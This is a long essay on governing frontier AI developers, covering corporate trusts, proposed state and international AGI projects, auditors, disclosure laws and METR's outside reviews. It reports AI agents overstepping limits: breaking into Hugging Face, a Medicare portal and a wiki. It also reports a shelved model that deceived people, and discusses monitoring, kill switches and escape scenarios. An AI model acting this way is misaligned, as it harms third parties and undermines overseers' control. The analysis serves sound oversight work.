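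Even the board's role is uncertain. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that the directors decide whether to release a dangerous model. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reports that the trust can block important decisions, but that four weeks before the public could buy shares, Anthropic had not disclosed the terms that govern it.

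Anthropic also gives the public a financial stake. It committed 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the closing price on 20 November, to a Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company wholly owns the fund and that the board can add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half. The money could do a lot of good, but the fund is not a check on Anthropic, because the company controls it and the shares carry no general votes.

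### A laboratory that taxpayers fund

Public funding removes investors. The Swiss AI Initiative, led by two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, is a working example. It received more than 20 million Swiss francs in grants and over 10 million hours of chip time on a national supercomputer. In September 2025 the universities and the supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training methods and data recipe anyone can inspect.

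The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights and learnt from 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, or about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total, which is below the European threshold for systemic risk. If chip time costs $2 an hour, the grants and computing together come to less than $50 million, while Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private sale. The Swiss project does well on openness, but it has never had to decide what to do with a dangerous model, and it could not publish the weights of such a model so freely.

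A public laboratory can also be secret. The US government owns Los Alamos, spends about $5 billion a year there and pays a contractor to run it. In 2014 a drum of waste packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground store and leaked radiation. The next year the Energy Department decided not to extend the contractor's agreement, and a new contractor took over in 2018. So the government can dismiss the contractor running a secret laboratory, but in this case it took four years and followed an accident that was impossible to hide.

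The larger worry about a public AI laboratory is that the government itself could misuse it. Ministers may want an advantage over another country or over their opponents at home, even if they don't need the laboratory to make a profit. The congressional committee that pressed for the hydrogen bomb against scientific advice, for example, was not seeking profit. Because the government would own and fund the laboratory and employ its staff, ministers would also face less resistance than an outsider would. Joint international projects would spread control among several governments, which would make them harder for any one government to misuse but probably slower to set up.

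### The model OpenAI shelved

A developer's good intentions are easiest to believe when it gives something up. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. It deceived people more than earlier models did and was more prone to exceed its instructions.

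OpenAI gave up something of value when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at doing tasks without human help. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) points to OpenAI's recent decisions to pause work on other models over similar concerns, and thinks the company deserves a fair bit of credit.

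How much credit OpenAI deserves depends on what an ordinary profit-seeking company would have done. Customers do not want an agent that lies to them and uses their accounts without permission, and OpenAI had already had a bad summer after its models broke into Hugging Face. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the announcement, so it already had new models to sell. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

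Suppose a company that put safety first would have shelved the model with a probability of 90 per cent, and a company that cared only about profit would have done so with a probability of 60 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two descriptions of OpenAI equally likely should now give the first a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. These figures are guesses, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that make the case decisive. A model that customers loved and only the safety staff distrusted would be a much stronger test.

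Outsiders also could not verify the details that matter most for oversight. They did not have the test results or the standard the model failed to meet, so they could not tell whether earlier models had met it. It was unclear whether the foundation's safety committee had any part in the decision, which Jackson calls "seemingly unilateral". It was also unclear from the announcement whether OpenAI's staff could keep using the model. If they could, the company had protected its customers from a deceptive system but not the staff and computers that will produce the system's successor.

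Jackson mainly objects that a private company should not make such a decision at all. One can agree and still welcome this outcome. The same few people could have decided the other way on the same evidence, and the public would then have had no result to compare with the company's assurances.

### Money, staff and mission drift

*Mission drift* occurs when an organisation's mission changes gradually without anyone deciding to abandon it. OpenAI's legal documents record some of this drift. A tax filing for 2023 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 left out the word "safely" and the clause about money. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns.

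Anthropic changed its most important promise, made in 2023, to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to do this alone, arguing that stopping while others carried on would not make anyone safer. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic likewise will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants the rest of its plan for pacing AI to bind the whole industry.

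A developer may change its policy because it has learned something, so a change is not always drift. Anthropic's reasoning may be right, and the company later delayed training a model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. A series of changes that all suit a company's commercial needs is a reasonable warning sign. By that measure OpenAI's record looks worse than Anthropic's, although the survival of OpenAI's foundation is one large exception.

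Money is the most obvious cause of drift. Anthropic has about $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so the company must keep selling at its current rate just to cover these bills, before it pays its staff. Financing can add to the pressure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Cancelling a product for safety reasons could therefore cost Anthropic both the sales and some of that funding. Google has since paid part of what it promised, and Zinner puts the remainder at $10 billion.

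Anthropic is unusually rich, so its governors could afford a long pause now. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before its listing, and it has since raised another $117 billion. Together, these sums would cover expenses at next year's level for about three and a half years with no revenue. A long pause may be unaffordable later, because the company has ordered its computers on the assumption that it will grow. Mowshowitz also reports that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. A trustee who wanted to stop that work would be opposing the plan that investors had just funded.

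Staff can resist drift or speed it up. Several founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and publicly complained that safety had taken second place to products. Such people are valuable witnesses, but each resignation removes somebody who would have objected to the next decision, and those who stay usually own shares. OpenAI's employees in 2023 were loyal to Altman and to one another, and hardly any backed the board. It therefore seems risky to give employees the deciding vote in a dispute between founders and trustees, as Anthropic's structure may do. They understand the technology far better than ordinary shareholders, but a halt to development could cost them much of their savings.

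### Who checks the trustees

Anthropic's trustees hold no shares in the company, which removes the simplest conflict of interest. Frazier nevertheless called the choice of five people as trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms renewable without limit. A trustee who displeases the others could therefore lose the position within a year. The trustees must notify a committee of Anthropic's board of any appointment, but they elected most of that board themselves.

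Four of the five places are filled. Lichtenberg lists Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, who formerly headed the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. They are accomplished and have reputations to protect. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters because they need someone to explain test results to them, and the people best able to do that work for Anthropic.

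The public sees little of how the trustees use their power. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against five goals it chose itself and ends with a commentary by the trust. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the report's foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." A more useful record would show when the trustees disagreed with management, what they asked for and whether they got it. The trustees could publish this after a delay and leave out the details of dangerous abilities.

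It is hard to see who would correct the trustees if they became lazy or too friendly with the founders. Shareholders can sue directors but have less power over the trustees who elect them. The attorneys general have a controlling charity to protect at OpenAI, but not here. Founders and employees together may be able to overrule the trust, but the trust is supposed to check them.

loops wants Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, which would at least let outsiders see who can remove a trustee and on what grounds. A law could go further and require that somebody outside the company appoint one or two trustees, and that the trust have money to hire its own technical staff. If a president made the appointments, he could use them to punish a company he disliked. A scientific academy would be a safer choice, provided it could find people who understood these systems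 and had no shares in the companies that build them.

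## Models that divide building, approving and inspecting

Anthropic's trustees choose one another and depend on the company's own staff to explain its test results. One way to correct such weaknesses is to give different tasks to bodies that do not answer to one another. A *mixed model* does this for AI, and it can be described by who builds the system, who approves the steps that need approval, who inspects the work, and who owns the result. A company without outside checks fills all four roles itself.

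| Model | Who builds | Who approves | Who inspects | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-run project | One national project, with company staff and contractors | An expert board with legal power from Congress | The project's own auditors, perhaps with a special inspector general | In effect, the government |
| International project | Companies under contract to an international body | Member countries, whose votes depend on their stakes | Member countries, without a separate inspectorate | The international body, in which the United States holds 52% |
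| Licensed private certifiers | Private companies | Nobody, though a certifier can withhold a certificate | Certifiers, which the government supervises | The companies |
| White House Accord | Private companies | The companies themselves | An internal team and a hired auditor, who both report to a committee of the board | The companies |

The first three models are proposals, while six companies have signed the fourth. In all four, assigning the roles to separate organisations is little evidence that those organisations are independent. If a developer hires its inspector and can replace it the next year, the two have much the same interests.

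### A single project run by the state

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) works out what safeguards would be needed if the US government took over the development of AGI and ran it as one project, without arguing that such a project is likely or wise. The government might not have to nationalise any companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept defence contracts, and he could arguably use it to reserve so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model, though that reading of the Act is contentious.

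The paper announces four priorities but lists three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to make very capable systems behave as people intend. It should stay able to give up the race if the evidence is bad. And its leaders should plan from the start for the world after AGI, including threats of attack from rival states. Seven safety features follow:

1. Technical teams report to the leadership at fixed intervals, whenever training compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangers. Staff can also file a formal dissent, anonymously if they wish, and a panel has to resolve it.
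2. Staff and the president can each halt training in an emergency, and work also stops at set checkpoints until the board lets it continue.
3. A civilian board of technical experts has legal authority to approve or forbid large training runs and internal uses of a model.
4. An audit team examines the safety work, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
5. A geopolitics division tracks foreign progress and plans for crises. It is separate from the builders, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.
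6. A verification project develops ways to check whether countries are keeping to a treaty that limits AI.
7. A plan for automated research limits what AI researchers may decide and how much they may speed up the work. If they made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it.

The emergency halt combines several of these features. Suppose a junior engineer sees a half-trained model trying to break out of its training environment. The engineer tells a designated colleague, who stops the run. This colleague has no contact with the model, in case it has learnt to manipulate people. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, the case reaches the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board decides whether training resumes. Hastings-Woodhouse compares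 this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production.

Her checkpoints cover the steps that matter most in a closed programme. A supermajority of the board must give approval before a training run starts, between its two main stages, before internal use, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical staff must present a safety case. She concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a watertight safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause.

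A single national project would remove the conflict between safety and competition with other American companies. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally because its rivals would carry on, whereas a monopoly could apply one threshold to all leading work in the country. But the project would still be racing China, and the officials who wanted to win that race would also decide how much risk to accept.

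#### If the government is the danger

Hastings-Woodhouse excludes concentration of power from her scope, and most of her safeguards depend on the government wanting to hear bad news. She models the emergency channel on an intelligence system that, in its first year, cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Such a channel is of little use when staff are worried about the president, since the president is the person it warns.

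The board would not help much either, because she wants it to focus on technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic decisions to others. A model that reliably obeyed a president who planned to ignore an election could have an excellent safety case. Her list of crises includes a group inside the project trying to seize power, and she suggests responding with an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Either might work against rogue contractors, but a president would be harder to stop because he or she commands the armed forces.

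Safeguards that send information or control outside the executive branch hold up better. An inspector general can demand records and hear from whistleblowers. The defence department must send its inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year, and they become public within 60 days, except for sensitive material. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025, and the law lets the defence secretary block some of the defence inspector general's investigations on national security grounds. Senate confirmation does not guarantee the board's independence. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one model for appointments, but Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

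The right to halt a training run would give worried staff a few hours. It covers dangerous models but not improper orders, though Congress could extend it to those. The verification project might constrain a bad government most, if it produced chips that could not do certain work without other countries' consent. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a conclusion by RAND, a research organisation, that controls built into chips are possible in principle but may take several years.

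### An international project

Other governments can restrain a national leader more directly if they share control of the project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a body called Intelsat for AGI, named after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

A small group of countries created Intelsat in 1964 under an interim agreement. Comsat, an American company, began with about 61 per cent of the ownership and managed the system. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped any one member's votes at 40 per cent. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Forethought's proposal borrows the small founding group, the weighted votes and the interim agreement. A permanent agreement would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

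Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share a strategic technology to get a deal quickly, but weaker evidence that the sharing would last. Other countries could bargain down the American share partly because Intelsat needed their traffic and money, whereas a country that controlled AGI might need very little from its partners five years after making a deal.

The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important for making advanced chips. Forethought leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work but would own the resulting models. Countries that stayed out but stopped training leading models would still get cheap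 access and some equity, while those that kept training them would lose all trade in AI.

#### Votes, keys and switches

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need a two-thirds majority.

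The two-thirds rule might not stop the United States from passing a major decision by itself. If companies bought all 23 points on offer, only 77 points would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5 per cent. It would have the same share at the start, before anyone had bought the 23 points, if only issued shares counted. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need almost 15 points from other countries, which is nearly everything the other eight founders hold.

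Forethought's summary closes this gap by also requiring two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree. The draft treaty at the end of the same note omits that condition. Negotiators would need to restore it, because it is the main legal limit on American power in the design.

Two technical safeguards would support the votes. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights so that at least six founders would have to act together to unlock them. Forethought suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for this. The key could be the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree five, with each founder given a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any six points determine the polynomial and so reveal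 the key, while five leave every possible key equally likely.

The encryption stops a government from quietly taking a stored model, but computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Whoever controlled the building could then try to copy the weights. A kill switch would help only until the copy reached a computer outside the project. If any one leader could use the switches, that leader could also hold the project to ransom. A footnote in the newsletter edition of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* expresses doubt that the United States would accept the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

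The author describes the note as work in progress and has larger worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and a greater concentration of power than under well-regulated private development. Since writing it, the author has become more hesitant, partly because commercial incentives may lead developers to solve alignment anyway. The author also now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software will speed up progress less than feared.

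With nine founders, no government would be judging only itself. But the project would have a different conflict of interest. It would license its own competitors, because members would need its permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations elsewhere. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

### One project or several regulated companies

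The strongest argument for a single project is that it reduces racing. A developer with no close rival can stop to investigate a problem, and Forethought thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. To gain this lead, the project it proposes would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in return for more control over the last stages of development. The risk is that the treaty collapses halfway, leaving the world with faster progress but not the added control.

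Regulation can provide some of the same benefit, since a legal waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would hold back every American company equally. Foreign developers could still catch up, but they could also do so if a national project paused.

Security is harder to judge. Hastings-Woodhouse cites another RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect model weights from the most capable states without government help. A single project would also give thieves fewer targets. If each of five companies had a 10 per cent chance of having its best model stolen in a given year, and these risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A single project could be easier to rob than any of the five companies and still have a lower overall risk of theft. However, a government could help to protect private companies without merging them.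 An international project would also have to trust more people from more countries. The spy Klaus Fuchs, for example, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation.

Having several AI companies is clearly safer than having one if the fear is that a small group will seize power. Each company's rivals have systems of similar strength and can expose an abuse or help others defend against it. Employees who refuse an order can also move to a rival, whereas under a monopoly they would have to leave the field. In 2023 the offer of jobs at Microsoft gave OpenAI's employees power over its directors, but the same kind of offer would protect employees who refused an illegal order from their chief executive.

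An international board could make up for some of this if six of nine governments really had to agree. A purely national project has no equivalent, and its leaders would have little reason to give up a monopoly once they had it. Strict regulation of several companies is therefore worth trying first. The case for merging them would be much stronger if they kept evading the rules or foreign spies kept stealing their models.

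### Private certifiers licensed by government

If several companies remain, someone has to inspect them, and a government agency may be too slow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to carry out the inspections. Developers that chose to take part would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return the law would protect them from some lawsuits.

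Suppose a criminal uses a company's model to empty people's bank accounts. The victims might sue the company in tort, the branch of law that deals with civil wrongs, for failing to take reasonable precautions. If a certifier had confirmed that the company met the higher standard, that certification would protect it from the claim. A company that had not joined would have to defend itself in court.

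Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, because nobody knows yet which approach works best. He also wants them to assess whole companies instead of individual models. He notes that companies change their models almost weekly, and a rule about companies could cover internal models as well as public ones. That would suit closed programmes, because inspectors would not have to wait for a release.

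The reward is less suited to models kept in-house, because it covers misuse by customers and those models have none. A company that sells some models would still want the certificate and might accept inspection of the rest to get it. But if a company kept all its future models internal, as some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI are proposing, it would have much less to gain from joining.

Competition between certifiers also encourages developers to shop for a lenient one. A strict certifier loses customers, so the others learn to review less thoroughly. Credit rating agencies faced this pressure before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they sold, and many securities with top ratings later failed.

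Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. The government decides which bodies may certify and continues to oversee them, so a certifier that approved every developer would risk losing its authorization. This would also deter developers from using a lax certifier if they lost their legal protection when it lost its authorization. However, officials have to discover that a certifier is lax before a disaster reveals it, so they would need enough technical staff to repeat some of its inspections.

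An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports a stronger remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For some factories, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Testing an AI model for deception is harder than measuring pollution, but the auditors' incentives would be similar.

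Random assignment would end some of the competition that Ball values. One compromise would be to let developers choose between approved standards while the government chose their inspectors. Under Ball's basic design, developers no longer certify themselves, and no single official can punish a developer by refusing approval. But the developer is still the inspector's customer, a conflict of interest that random assignment with central payment would largely remove.

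### The White House Accord

American companies have so far accepted a lighter arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers.

Internal controls first monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after deployment. An internal team then checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls again. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from the staff and the auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

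If a model starts attacking another company's servers during a test, the monitoring software should raise an alarm, and both the internal team and the auditor should already have checked that it can. If the staff on duty dismiss the alarm, as they did at OpenAI in June, the committee should hear about it and demand changes. These layers of oversight are useful because they also apply to models that a company never releases.

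The last layer addresses a real weakness. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff some months before the company's models broke into other organisations' computers. Directors who heard such warnings directly could overrule the executives, but only if they were willing to, and OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that overruling executives can be hard.

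#### What the accord leaves to the companies

Under the accord, the companies write their own controls and hire their own auditors, and no outsider gains the power to stop a training run. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they will help decide what counts as passing an inspection.

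The engineers who build a control no longer make the final decision on whether it works, which is an improvement. But everyone who checks them depends on the company for a salary, a fee or a seat on the board. Financial auditing shows the danger. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved misleading accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress required independent directors to hire a listed company's auditor, restricted the other services the auditor could sell, and created a body to inspect auditors. The accord includes independent directors but no body to inspect the auditors.

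Even people who signed the accord do not treat it as sufficient. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start, though Sacks celebrated the companies for "accepting responsibility". Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks. The accord itself states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Congress is at an impasse.

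#### What has happened since

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. It asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including model control and accountability (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

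The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the signatories, a list that now had SpaceX in place of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor by the end of December. By the same date they will announce how they plan to introduce the technical controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

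Under these dates, an auditor could start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The board committees, which are supposed to make sure that companies fix what the auditors find, will only "aim" to meet by the end of January.

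## What overseers learn with the developer's cooperation

The companies that signed the White House Accord will choose much of what their new auditors see. An overseer starts out not knowing which tests a developer ran and which it abandoned, what its agents did last week, or which of its engineers are worried, and it learns most of this from the developer it is supposed to check.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why someone with private information might reveal even mediocre news. Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally likely, and nobody can fake a published score. Outsiders who hear nothing from a developer might first assume it has the average score, 50. Developers with more than 50 then have a reason to publish. The silent ones now average 25, so those with more than 25 publish too, and the process continues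 until only the worst stay silent.

The argument fails if some developers have an innocent reason for silence. Suppose half of them must keep their scores confidential, good or bad, because the details would help competitors. Outsiders would then expect a silent developer to score about 41 on average, so a developer that is free to publish will stay silent if its score is lower than that. About three in ten of the silent developers would be hiding a poor score, and outsiders could not tell which ones. AI developers often do have good reasons for confidentiality, so an overseer needs either a law that compels disclosure or some way to look at the confidential evidence itself.

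### Required reports

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, roughly defined as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Each developer must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

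The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot request them, because the law exempts them from the state's public records act. From January 2027, the office must report every year on the safety incidents developers told it about, but only in anonymised and combined form.

A company has to summarise only the assessments it makes, so one that studies its internal models less closely has less to report. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $7.6 million an hour, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal about eight minutes of that revenue.

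An investigation could hurt a developer more than the fine. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models. A subpoena can force a developer to hand over the records behind a summary. But an attorney general usually needs some sign of trouble first, and in this case OpenAI's models had already broken into other organisations' computers.

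Better questions would help even without an investigation. The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose are useful largely because many of them are numbers. If a company reports that human experts reviewed 60 per cent of changes to its training process in one quarter and 20 per cent in the next, the state learns something specific, whatever the company concludes about the risk, and an inspector could later check the figures against the logs. A company can game a number, for instance by having an expert glance at every change, but a false number is still easier to expose than an optimistic summary.

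### The Medicare breach and voluntary notice

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

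This definition will often exclude cases where an agent breaks into someone else's database, and the developer then decides whether to tell the victim. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

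OpenAI's delay may have been partly due to its engineers not understanding the significance of their agents' unauthorised traffic until an audit in July. Either that audit uncovered the Medicare breach and OpenAI waited at least a month before telling the government, or the audit missed an intrusion into a government health system. Voluntary reporting depends on a company noticing an incident and being willing to report it, and for weeks at least one of these conditions was not met.

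Australian law would not necessarily have filled the gap. Its data breach rules require the organisation that holds the data to give notice, but that organisation may not know that anyone has broken in.

Another incident, like the Medicare case, was disclosed late. Nolan describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew about it for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers had revealed it. By early October the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to misaligned activity by its agents, and it has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure.

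A developer can reasonably object that early alarms are often wrong, and that it takes time to work out which of a hundred organisations an agent touched. European data protection law deals with the same difficulty. An organisation that discovers a breach of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator, and can supply the details later. An AI developer could send a similar short notice to anyone whose systems its agents may have entered, without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

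### Outside review

For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March. This included the raw *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

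METR looked for means, motive and opportunity, much as a detective would, and based its warning about small rogue deployments on all three.

The terms were better than some METR had accepted before. Earlier agreements had required it to submit certain reports for approval, whereas these four companies could not block the industry-wide report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits after reading their comments.

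However, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the exercise without any public notice. This recreates the problem of the silent developers. If two other companies had joined, disliked METR's findings and left, the public would have read only about the remaining four. Nothing suggests that this happened, but outsiders would not have known if it had.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public detail about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing detail was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting evidence was removed without mention. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Avoiding them probably made it easier to get four rivals into one study, but a regulator would want those comparisons when deciding whom to inspect first.

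#### Reviews of Anthropic's own reports

METR also reviews Anthropic's own risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low, though not negligible. On many points METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering its questions in good faith.

A careful reviewer can find weaknesses in a developer's safety argument. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about the model's use. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also pointed out that AI could add to the danger by substantially speeding up AI research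 before automating it completely.

If METR had seen only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The outside review therefore added most where METR did not depend on Anthropic.

In the next round, METR examined whether Anthropic's models might act against people's intentions when the stakes were high, and published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in October. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. But it thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's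 case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

Agreement on those grounds will not last long, because Anthropic is working to remove the limits on the models' abilities. The review also shows how redactions can mislead the public. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

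A third assessment that year, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early warning is meant to leave time to prepare, but METR published this view on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing, and a developer can train and start using another model in that time.

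In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk but criticised the case for it or the company's view of its warning threshold. An honest reviewer would do this if the risk was low, but a reviewer anxious to keep its access might do the same. METR's frankness about the miscounted survey answer and the weak monitoring supports the first explanation, though a review in which METR thinks a risk is high would be a better test.

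Many outside tests are much shallower than these. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and could see the model's chain of thought on only two of those days. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, six days of access. Nolan notes that critics thought METR had too little time and access to investigate the break-in.

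### Evaluators inside the company

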